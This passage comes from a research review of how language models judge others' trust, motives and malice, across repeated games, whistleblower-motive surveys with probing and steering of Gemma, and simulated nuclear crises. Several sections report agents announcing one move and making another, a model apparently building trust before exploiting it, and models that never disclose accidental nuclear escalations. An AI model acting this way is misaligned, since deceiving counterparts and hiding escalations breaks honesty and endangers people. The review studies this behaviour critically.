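| Public goods | Each puts up to 5 tokens into a pot that grows by half before all share it | 2.1 / 26% | 3.2 / 20% | 1.6 / 88% |
| Weakest link | Effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 3.7 / 15% | 5.0 / 0% | 3.7 / 25% |

The scores vary as much between games as between models. They mostly follow what the agents had seen, with a correlation of about −0.87 between mean trust and broken announcements across the 18 combinations. Every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma, and the Claude agents then gave each other a mean trust score of 1.00. They gave 4.93 after the first round of the weakest-link game, where no Claude agent broke its announcement. Even these earliest scores come after a full round of play, so none of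 them shows whether the agents expected good faith beforehand. The scores do show that the models revise their stated trust in a sensible direction and that much of their distrust was deserved.

The scores also reflect whether agents do what they say, which is different from whether they treat others well. The five Llama agents in the diner's dilemma almost always announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Each earned $2.99 per round, compared with $2.00 if all had ordered the expensive dish, but they still rated each other near the bottom of the scale.

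The opposite happened when one GPT agent joined four Claude agents. All five ordered the expensive dish in nearly every round. At first they announced the cheap dish, but they soon announced their real orders. When the GPT agent announced first, the Claude agents' trust in this openly selfish partner rose from 2.8 to 4.1. Shi and colleagues describe the same development for one Claude agent among four GPT agents, but their detailed results fit that description less well. Deception there averaged 44 per cent for the Claude agent and 66 per cent for the GPT agents, and the Claude agent's trust in the others ended at only 2.2.

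### Did the trusting agents lose out?

A single Llama agent did badly in the diner's dilemma. When it announced first in a group with four GPT agents, it earned $0.82 per round while they earned $2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing what the others promised. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments and that GPT and Claude do not.

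The trust scores support this only in part. The Llama agent gave the GPT agents average scores between 1.2 and 1.8, which means it reported expecting them to lie. Its trust in the Claude agents was higher and rose from about 2 to 3.3 even as it lost money to them. If the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds among GPT agents and 52 per cent among Claude agents. It therefore cooperated more with the Claude agents, which it trusted more, and it also lost more money to them.

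But Llama also ordered the cheap dish almost every time when it played with copies of itself, to which it gave an average trust score of 1.1, so stated trust can't explain that choice. Compliance with announcements, meaning how often one agent's move matched what another had announced, is no clearer as evidence. Llama's orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55 per cent of the time, while the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcements 80 per cent of the time, the reverse of what we would expect if only Llama took announcements seriously.

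The result also depends on the make-up of the group. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned $4.38 each, $2.85 more than the GPT agents did. In the other games, the lone Llama agent lost less or nothing. An agent that cooperates with defectors will lose money in the diner's dilemma whether or not it trusts them, and this experiment doesn't establish that the lone Llama agent lost money because it trusted the others.

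### First moves

An agent makes its first move in a repeated game before it has any evidence about its partner, so that move should reflect its prior expectations more closely than a trust score does. Affonso's figures below show the percentage of cooperative moves for selected models.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
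| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Most of these models open by cooperating, but an agent could do that even if it thought nearly everyone would cheat it. Suppose that in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. A player who defects throughout gets 14 points against tit-for-tat and 10 against the constant defector. A player who cooperates first, then copies the partner until defecting in the last round, gets 32 and 9 points, respectively. Cooperating first therefore has the higher expected score if there is more than a 1 in 19 chance, about 5 per cent, that the partner plays tit-for-tat.

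The final round helps distinguish the reasons for cooperating. Nobody can retaliate after round 10, so a player who cares only about points will defect in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of games in round 9 and in none in round 10, so it probably cooperated earlier to earn points from partners it expected to reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of its final rounds, which suggests that it gave some weight to fairness or to the other player's points. Affonso notes, however, that it may not have reasoned backward from the end.

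Opening with defection can have causes other than distrust, although the low threshold for cooperating makes it look like better evidence of distrust. A player would also defect in every round if it expected its partner to cooperate no matter what, since that would earn it 50 points, or if it had learned from a textbook that rational players always defect in a game with a known end. GPT-5 Nano's written reasoning suggests the textbook explanation. It used the words "optimal" and "equilibrium" about three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and the word "trust" less than a tenth as often.

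A model's first move also depends heavily on the set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 opened with cooperation in all 72 of its cooperation trials in Affonso's study, whose games include a diner's dilemma. In Shi and colleagues' diner's dilemma, five copies of the same model all ordered the expensive dish in the first round, after announcing that they wouldn't. Shi and colleagues had told the agents to maximise their outcomes and asked them to plan privately what to do and say. The model's view of strangers probably didn't differ this much between the two experiments. The instructions probably changed what it was trying to achieve, and perhaps suggested that the others would be scheming too.

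### How quickly do models revise after a betrayal?

Early work gave language models a reputation as kind, forgiving players, but the evidence was mixed. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello called their study of the prisoner's dilemma *Nicer than humans*, while Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after a single bad experience. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025), a model usually defected in the first few turns and switched to cooperating if its partner cooperated, but it did not easily forgive a partner who had defected early. Its opening defections can't have reflected a settled belief that the partner was hostile, because a few cooperative moves were enough to change its play.

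Newer frontier models rarely cooperate right after a partner defects. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini did so 18.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.8 per cent for GPT-5.4, 4.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Some other models were more lenient, including DeepSeek R1 at 22.8 per cent. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated 22.2 per cent of the time after a defection, but even less after its partner had cooperated, so its figure probably doesn't reflect forgiveness.

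These figures don't justify Affonso's description of the Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders". Tit-for-tat also never cooperates immediately after its partner defects, but it resumes cooperating once the partner does. A grudge would show only if a player kept defecting after its partner returned to cooperation. The figures also include games against programs that always defect, where forgiving would be a mistake.

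*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested revision more directly by changing the partner's strategy mid-game. Models matched against 240 known strategies were "nice" (inclined to open with cooperation), "provocable" and "generous". After a switch, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt, compared with 5.4 for people. This is weak evidence, since there were only ten human participants and the paper elsewhere describes the models as slower than people to adapt.

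How much an agent should lower its trust after a defection depends on how often a well-meaning partner would defect. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that its partner means well. If well-meaning partners defect in 5 per cent of rounds and hostile ones in 80 per cent, a single defection should lower its confidence to 36 per cent. If well-meaning partners defect in 20 per cent of rounds, perhaps because they make mistakes, its confidence should fall only to 69 per cent. Sobotka and colleagues estimated likelihoods of this kind for poker by giving the opposing model each card it might hold and recording the probability it gave the observed bet. The same approach could show whether a model that stops cooperating after one defection is too suspicious.

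### Distrust or payoff-following?

To distinguish distrust from payoff-following, an experiment should record what a model expects its partner to do as well as the model's own move. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes the reasoning of a model told that its partner in a one-shot dilemma made decisions 60 per cent similar to its own. In one answer, the model defected because both players were "independently maximizing their own total points" and would both see that defection was dominant. In another, it cooperated, reasoning that the partner had a 60 per cent chance of reaching the same conclusion as itself and a 40 per cent chance of following the standard rational strategy and defecting. In both answers, the model assumed that a partner who reasons independently will defect, without accusing the partner of bad faith. Its moves differed because it reasoned differently about the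 similarity.

The 30-round games of Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube come closest to the experiment needed, because they track a default agent's belief about its opponent alongside its move. Against an opponent that played at random, the model gave the correct description an average probability of only 0.26, yet it made the best move 87 per cent of the time by defecting, which is the safe choice against a random player. The model also leaned towards defection when it failed to recognise a grim player, one that cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects. So an agent may defect because it hasn't identified its partner's strategy, without believing that the partner is hostile.

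Defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, free riding in a public goods game and Gemini 3 Pro's collapse in round 10 are therefore evidence only of payoff-following, because each is a selfish player's best move whatever it expects others to do. The same is true of GPT-5 Nano's near-total defection, because the model played almost the same way whether its partner had just cooperated or defected. Its refusal to send money in trust games might reflect low expectations of receivers' generosity, not their honesty. Distrust in the stricter sense appears in Shi and colleagues' trust scores, where agents rated others as likely to lie, usually after those others had broken their word.

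## What motives do models read into other people's conduct?

A trust score shows how reliable an agent thinks its partner is, but not what it thinks the partner wants. To study how people judge motives, psychologists describe an incident and ask why someone in it acted as they did. Some people read hostile intent into incidents that could easily be accidents, a tendency called hostile attribution bias. When another driver cuts in front of them, for example, they see an attack where others would see carelessness. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) cites research linking this bias to aggressive behaviour and to several psychiatric disorders, including anxiety, depression and schizophrenia.

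The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire measures the bias with 15 short stories in which something unpleasant happens to the respondent. The other person clearly acts on purpose in five stories and by accident in another five, and the intention is unclear in the remaining five. In one story, the respondent walks past a group of teenagers and hears them laugh. Respondents write why they think the other person acted that way and how they would respond. They also rate how deliberate the act was, how angry it would make them and how much they blame the person. Trained raters then score the written answers for hostility and aggression. The ambiguous stories are the most useful for detecting a bias, because a respondent who sees hostility in the intentional ones is reading them correctly.

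Lyu and colleagues used language models only to score people's answers. They finetuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and Flan-T5-Large on half of the answers from 85 people with traumatic brain injury and 85 without. The models' scores for the other half agreed with those of the human raters. But a model can learn to recognise suspicious answers without tending to give them, so we can't infer from its scoring what it would write about the teenagers. No published study seems to have given the questionnaire to language models as respondents. The experiment would be easy to run, though the models' training data may include enough about the questionnaire for them to recognise a healthy answer.

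### A doctor who reports a colleague

The closest evidence comes from two studies of whistleblowing with the same lead researcher. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with people who had read the same story. In the story, the reader is a physician at a hospital where a colleague, Dr Schmitt, has billed a health insurer for treatments that never took place. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, he tells nobody, the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

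Respondents rate 12 statements about what Dr Bauer wanted, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements cover each of four motives: duty ("do the right thing"), concern for others ("help others"), self-interest ("gain an advantage for themselves") and intent to harm ("humiliate others"). The researchers call these motives deontic, prosocial, individualistic and competitive. Intent to harm comes closest to bad faith, though the two aren't quite the same. A doctor who reports real fraud out of spite hasn't lied to anyone, unless he claims to be acting from duty. Still, a model that readily suspects strangers should see some intent to harm in Dr Bauer's conduct.

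The human ratings come from *Motive attributions shape judgments of whistleblowers' moral characters* (2026), by Brotzeller and colleagues. One sample of 125 people read the story as a recent event in their own team, and another of 742 read it as something they had heard about later. Each model answered 200 times for every ending in both versions, each time as a member of the German public with a given age, gender and student status. The table shows the mean ratings in the larger human sample, followed by the average for the five models.

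| What Dr Bauer did | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet | 2.3 / 2.7 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 3.3 / 3.6 | 1.9 / 1.5 |
| Told the compliance department | 5.1 / 5.8 | 3.4 / 5.1 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 2.1 / 1.3 |
| Told the authorities | 4.9 / 5.8 | 3.2 / 5.1 | 2.7 / 1.8 | 2.3 / 1.3 |
| Told a newspaper | 3.5 / 5.6 | 2.7 / 4.7 | 3.7 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 1.8 |

When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the models attributed more duty and concern to him than people did, and less self-interest and malice. The gap in perceived malice was widest when he went to the press, which made people much more suspicious but hardly affected the models.

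Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b rated the silent doctor as more self-interested than people did, at 4.84 and 4.66 compared with 3.28. Gemini's rating for duty rose from 1.01, near the minimum, when he kept quiet to a full 6.00 when he told the compliance department or the authorities. The models seem to have inferred good motives from good acts and bad motives from bad ones, while people were more ambivalent. In the smaller human sample, people rated a doctor who reported no higher on concern for others than one who didn't, but every model rated him higher, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points.

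Comparing verdicts alone would have missed this, because the models ranked Dr Bauer's moral character across the four endings much as people did. People who thought he wanted to harm his colleague tended to think worse of his character, but this link was weaker in four of the five models. Some of the differences may come from how models use rating scales. Depending on the model, 45 to 71 per cent of answers gave the maximum rating to all three statements about duty. But scale use wouldn't explain why reporting the fraud raised the models' ratings for concern and left people's unchanged.

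Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave the same story to Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, and to four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the Claude models rated his intent to harm lower than people did, by between 0.08 points (almost no difference) and 1.71 points, depending on the model and the ending. Both studies use the same scenario and human data, so the second doesn't show that models are equally charitable about other kinds of conduct.

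### Malice in free text

The rating scales mention malice explicitly, so Wu and Shi also examined which motives respondents mention unprompted. Brotzeller and colleagues had asked 201 people to explain in their own words the behavior of Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that his colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Depending on the ending, he keeps quiet or reports it inside the company, to the regulator or to a newspaper. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then classified all the answers, with no labels showing which ones people had written.

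People named a harmful motive, such as revenge, in 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of their answers, depending on the ending. Gemma did so in 0 to 1 per cent. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma's share rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. When they instead added a sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair, the share was only 0 to 7 per cent, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the rise.

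Gemma can therefore attribute malice, but it seems to do so only when given a reason, and then it may do so too readily. Stephan's silence spares his colleagues trouble, yet when he had a grudge and kept quiet, 69 per cent of the completions still gave him a harmful motive. The mention of a grudge may have been enough to produce these answers, regardless of what his silence would achieve. Nobody showed the grudge sentence to people, so we don't know whether they would have reacted as strongly.

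The percentages also mean different things for people and for Gemma. If one in ten human answers mentions malice, perhaps one person in ten is suspicious. But Gemma's completions all come from one system, which could assign malice a probability of 10 per cent and still nearly always name a more probable motive. The completions are also sensitive to irrelevant details. With the sentence about the armchair, the share naming duty rose from 35 to 72 per cent when Stephan reported inside the company, and fell from 25 to 2 per cent when he went to a newspaper.

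### What the model represents and what it reports

A model might give low ratings for malice because it registers little in the story. Or it might register malice but understate it in its ratings, perhaps because post-training discouraged it from criticizing someone who reports fraud. High ratings for virtue could likewise reflect what the model registers or something it adds when answering. Wu and Shi used linear probes on Gemma to distinguish these possibilities.

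The researchers first wrote 70 everyday stories, with help from a language model. Each has four versions that differ only in the stated motive. In one story, Tom tells the landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog. Depending on the version, he does this because the lease forbids pets, because the dog is alone all day, because he hopes to move into the tenant's larger flat, or because he wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. Three volunteers judged the motives and agreed with the researchers' labels 98 per cent of the time.

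The researchers then gave Gemma these stories in the same survey format as the whistleblower scenario and recorded its activations just before it answered. For each motive, they trained a probe on these activations to distinguish stories that state that motive from the others. They also recorded the probability Gemma assigned to each digit from 1 to 6 at the same point, and used the probability-weighted average of the digits as its rating.

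The probe's output and the rating are in different units, so Wu and Shi used the stories to put both on one scale. For intent to harm, 0 is the average for stories about duty and 1 is the average for stories about spite. For duty, the two are swapped. Concern for others and self-interest are paired in the same way. If s is the probe's output for Dr Bauer, and m₀ and m₁ are its averages for the stories that define 0 and 1, the internal reading is (s − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

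The expressed reading comes from applying the same formula to the ratings. Suppose Gemma's ratings for intent to harm average 1.5 for stories about duty and 4 for stories about spite. A rating of 2 for Dr Bauer then becomes (2 − 1.5) / (4 − 1.5), or 0.2. Readings can fall below 0 or rise above 1 if his case is more extreme than the stories.

Gemma's expressed reading of a motive should be lower than its internal reading if it suppressed the motive, and higher if it exaggerated the motive. The table gives the internal reading followed by the expressed one.

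| Motive | Told the compliance department | Told the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 / 1.18 | 0.66 / 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 / 0.79 | 0.08 / 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 / −0.15 | −0.15 / −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 / −0.02 | 0.16 / 0.01 |

Both readings for intent to harm are close to 0, and the differences between them are not statistically significant. The low ratings therefore seem to reflect a weak signal inside the model, not suppression of a stronger one. To check that the probe could detect malice in this scenario, the researchers added sentences to the text. When the text said that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. When it only gave him a reason for resentment, the internal reading rose by 0.24 and the expressed reading by 0.20.

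Slight suppression remains possible, because the two differences for intent to harm, −0.12 and −0.15, lie at the very edge of their 95 per cent intervals, in the direction expected from suppression. The evidence on self-interest is also weaker, because the probe missed a motive that the story only implied. A sentence making the two doctors rivals for a position raised Gemma's rating for self-interest by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03. Gemma evidently used information that the probe didn't detect. Wu and Shi caution that a reading near zero means only that there is no linear signal in the direction they measured.

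They also looked for hidden malice in the base model, the version before post-training. Its internal readings for intent to harm were no higher than the finished model's, but its ratings varied too little for a full comparison.

Gemma appears to add virtuous motives when it answers, since its ratings for duty and concern were much higher than the internal readings. The internal reading for concern for others stayed close to the level of stories about self-interest, while Gemma's rating was about three quarters of the way to the level of stories about concern. Its rating for duty exceeded its average for characters whose stories said they acted from duty. The internal reading for duty did distinguish stated from implied duty, rising to between 0.84 and 0.92 when the scenario said that Dr Bauer believed reporting was his professional duty.

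Gemma's answers don't always attribute more virtue to people than its internal readings do, however. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, its expressed reading for duty was −0.28, below its internal reading of 0.10, although its rating for concern still exceeded the internal reading. For duty at least, its answers exaggerate the contrast between good and bad conduct.

### Changing the activations

A probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, so Wu and Shi also tested whether changing the activations would change the ratings. For each motive, they took the average activation for stories that state it and subtracted the average for stories that state its opposite. They multiplied this difference by a strength, α, and added it to Gemma's activations at the point where it answers, so α = 1 adds the whole difference.

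Before its activations were changed, Gemma rated intent to harm an average of 0.70 points lower than people did. Pushing the activations towards intent to harm closed this gap at α = 0.88. A similar push towards self-interest closed a gap of 0.89 points at α = 0.92. The ratings respond to these activations, but raising them to people's level took nearly the full difference in activations between a story about duty and one about spite.

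Pushing Gemma towards or away from one motive also changed its ratings for others, and no single change reproduced the human pattern. Pushing towards either intent to harm or self-interest raised the ratings for both, as well as the rating for concern, which was already too high. Pushing away from duty hardly lowered the duty rating until α reached 0.8, after which it fell steeply. At α = 0.90 the duty rating matched people's, but the rating for concern was 0.81 points below theirs.

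Wu and Shi conclude that the two biases need different remedies. Developers could in principle correct exaggerated virtue by calibrating a model's answers against human data, but calibration wouldn't create a suspicion the model had never formed.

### An observer with nothing to lose

These studies don't directly measure how much good faith a default agent assumes, because every respondent had a persona. The details of the persona made little difference in Wu and Dreher's study, where an age gap of about 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points. But every prompt asked for the view of an ordinary member of the public, so the model may have predicted such a person's answer, which could differ from what it would assume when acting for itself.

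Dr Bauer also did something commendable whenever he reported the fraud. Hostile attribution bias concerns harm whose intention is unclear, and a model that attributes good motives to a man who exposes fraud might still attribute hostile ones to a neighbour that moves troops to the border. Misjudging Dr Bauer has no consequences for the model, whereas a government that wrongly trusts an inspection offer could end up with a nuclear-armed neighbour. The government could reasonably want more evidence of sincerity than an observer does.

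Wu and Shi read activations only from Gemma. The other models' ratings are similar, but we can't tell from ratings alone whether they arise in the same way. Nobody knows how many whistleblowers act out of spite, so the models' more charitable ratings may be closer to the truth than the human average.

### Expecting people to be rational

Wu and Shi compare this charity with another way models idealise people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices between gambles. For example, one option might be a certain $50 and the other a 55 per cent chance of $100. The gamble is worth $55 on average, but many people would take the certain $50. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise average winnings, whereas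 people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people do.

People also tend to overestimate each other's rationality. In another experiment, the models read descriptions of 47 choices between sets of items, such as sweets, and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular item. For the choices involving sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to the ranking implied by rational choice. A model that overestimates people's rationality may therefore still seem quite human.

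Models also overestimate their opponents' reasoning in a guessing game, according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and in a common version the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and perfectly rational players who expect each other to be rational choose 0. The models often lost because they expected people to reason further than people did. The study tested newer models than Liu and colleagues did, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (The Daily Star, *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*).

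Models don't always play as if they expect others to be rational. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that people's contributions to a public good fell over time, while models' contributions stayed flat or rose. A model that cared only about its own tokens and expected everyone else to be rational and selfish would have contributed nothing.

Expecting rationality is also different from expecting malice. The gambles affect only the person choosing, so predicting that people will choose well in them is not a prediction about how they treat others. Even rational self-interest differs from malice. Suppose a player values an outcome at their own points plus w times the other player's points. Then w is 0 for a self-interested player, positive for one who cares about the other player, and negative for a malicious one.

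In the stag hunt, self-interest and malice lead to different choices. A self-interested hunter who is sure its partner will choose stag also chooses stag, because it gets 4 points instead of 3 for hare. A malicious hunter with the same expectation and w = −0.5 subtracts half its partner's points from its own, so stag is worth 4 − 2 = 2 to it and hare is still worth 3. It chooses hare, giving up a point to leave its partner with nothing.

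An agent that expects self-interest can therefore rely on incentives. If its neighbour might be enriching uranium in secret, the agent can use inspections and penalties to make cheating unprofitable. These would work less well against a neighbour that is willing to accept losses to do harm. But self-interest can also lead to bad faith. If the neighbour could gain by hiding its centrifuges and was confident of getting away with it, an agent that assumed rational self-interest would expect it to hide them. So a model that sees little malice in people may still expect them to deceive it when they could gain by doing so.

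## Do models presume hostility when they play states in a crisis?

In a simulated crisis, a model has to act on its own judgement of a rival's intentions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run nations by choosing moves from a menu, and several tended to escalate conflicts. The nations had written profiles, so the models weren't acting as default agents, and much newer models have since appeared. Researchers still disagree about why models escalate, and a model may strike without expecting its rival to strike first.

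### What Payne's leaders knew about each other

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the fullest record of how models judge a rival state. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, State Alpha and State Beta. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

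Each turn had three phases. The model first assessed the situation and rated its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on cities. A full-scale conventional assault had a value of 80, and a tactical nuclear strike 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their values.

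Both sides committed to an action before seeing the other's signal. The opponent saw a signal only in the next turn's record, beside the action it was supposed to announce. A false signal therefore couldn't mislead the opponent about that action, though it could affect what the opponent believed later.

The prompts gave each player a personality and an intelligence assessment of its opponent, so none of them was a default agent. President Alpha was cautious and worried about looking weak, while Premier Beta was cunning, dramatic and unpredictable. Alpha read that Beta's leader was erratic and that his tolerance for risk was "dangerously high". Beta read that Alpha was an imperialist power whose leader was obsessed with his image and listened to advisers who profited from confrontation. In one scenario, the prompt added that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear first strike.

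The briefings gave the models grounds for distrust before anyone had deceived them. On the first turn of one game, GPT-5.2 repeated from its briefing that its opponent's predictability was low and concluded that it should expect surprises. On the third turn of another, it described Gemini's leader as erratic and dangerously tolerant of risk, citing the leadership profile. This description mostly restates the briefing, although Payne writes that such characterisations "emerged organically". Because the briefings in every game included assessments of the opponent, the results can't show what the models would have assumed without them.

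But the models didn't always accept what they read. When the prompt included a warning of an imminent first strike, Claude noted that the intelligence was only moderately reliable, and its first move was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

### Did distrust follow broken signals?

The table compares each model's conduct with the ratings its opponents gave it, and gives the accuracy of the model's own forecasts in points on the scale of actions.

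| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action exceeded signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponents rated its signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents rated its signals not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Average forecast error | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average forecast bias | 6 too aggressive | 43 too restrained | 55 too aggressive |

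The models' ratings of their opponents' credibility broadly matched how those opponents behaved. Claude and GPT-5.2 mostly did what they announced, and their opponents rated their signals highly credible about half the time, even though the briefings described a dangerous rival. Gemini didn't follow through on half its signals and received much lower ratings. But Payne reports averages over whole games, so we can't see how the models rated each other on the first turn or how far the ratings fell after the first broken signal.

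The software also helped distrust persist. The record of past moves covered only five turns, but when a state took a nuclear-level action far beyond what it had signalled, a reminder stayed in the prompt for longer, losing about 15 per cent of its weight each turn. The prompt had no similar reminder for promises kept under pressure.

The match rates use an awkward definition: an action matches a signal if it falls within 50 points of it. A leader who announces military exercises (40) and then launches a full-scale assault (80) has matched the signal, but one who announces a nuclear test (250) and instead makes a nuclear threat (350) has not. Claude matched its signals for 84 per cent of actions below 200 but usually exceeded them at higher levels, and Payne argues from this that it built trust when stakes were low and exploited it later. The wide gaps between nuclear options may explain part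 of the difference between low and high levels.

Two of the examples are also weaker evidence of deception than they appear. Payne quotes Claude as acknowledging its strategy, but in the quoted passage Claude says it is exceeding the action it expected from its opponent, not its own signal. Claude did exceed its own signal on that turn, signalling 175 and choosing 850. In the other example, GPT-5.2 spent much of a game announcing more than it did and then launched a devastating strike. But it both signalled and chose 725 on that final turn, and the gap between its signal and the strike came from a simulated accident that raised the action to 1000.

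The forecasts show no shared presumption of hostility. On average, Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression, GPT-5.2 underestimated it, and Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. These averages don't measure the models' default assumptions, because they include many turns on which the models had already seen much of their opponent's behavior.

Expecting hostility is different from expecting bad faith. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear threats as bluffs shortly before a nuclear attack. It presumed the threats were insincere, so it expected restraint. In open-ended games, however, GPT-5.2's opponents believed its signals of restraint and escalated because they felt safe, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of those games against other models. When it saw Claude's actions go beyond Claude's signals, GPT-5.2 attributed this to incompetence ("poor self-calibration")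 rather than bad faith.

### Accidents that looked deliberate

The whistleblowing studies couldn't test how models judge harm that may have been unintended, but Payne's game included such harm. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that side knew the change was an accident. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompt encouraged models to consider disclosing their accidents, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended.

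The opponents treated these accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Whether it was an error depends on how often the rival had deliberately exceeded its signals. Suppose 10 per cent of a rival's nuclear-level moves exceed its signal by accident, and it deliberately exceeds its signal in 60 per cent of the others. The chance that a move exceeding the signal was an accident is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 16 per cent, so "deliberate" is the better guess. If the rival deliberately exceeds its signal in only 10 per cent of the others, the chance of an accident is about 53 per cent.

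Both reactions that Payne quotes are to accidents by Claude, which often escalated further than it had signaled at nuclear levels. In one, Gemini points out that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns. These examples don't show a model reading malice into an accident by a rival it had reason to trust.

### A security dilemma without profiles

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used default agents. The prompt identified each agent as, for example, "Agent A" in a repeated strategic game, and gave it no country, history or character. In each period, the agents simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent did worst if it did nothing while the other attacked.

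In the baseline version, two agents played for an unknown number of periods, which the program capped at ten. Each of the other three versions made one change. One added a third agent, one told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and one let them send public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games in total. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

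| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period, before either agent had any evidence about the other. The war rate overstates how many agents attacked, because one attacker is enough to start a war. Only one agent attacked in 25 of the 52 wars, so 79 of the 160 agents attacked, or about half. In those one-sided wars, two copies of the same model received nearly identical prompts and made opposite choices, so for some models even the opening move varied a good deal from run to run.

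An attack in the first period looks like a sign of distrust, but how much it shows depends heavily on whether payoffs add up over time, which the prompt doesn't specify. Suppose the payoffs are those of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0 points), and an agent assigns probability p to the other never attacking and 1 − p to it attacking at once. If the payoffs count only once, attacking is better whatever p is. If they add up over n periods, attacking immediately yields 1 + 4p points on average and doing nothing throughout yields 3np, so restraint is better whenever p is greater than 1 / (3n − 4).

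That threshold is 0.5 for a two-period game and about 0.04 for a ten-period game. An agent that expects a long game with accumulating payoffs must be extremely suspicious to attack at once. One that expects a short game, or thinks only the final outcome counts, could attack without being especially suspicious. The baseline results therefore don't establish that GPT-5 expected an attack, or that Sonnet trusted its partner more than GPT-5 did.

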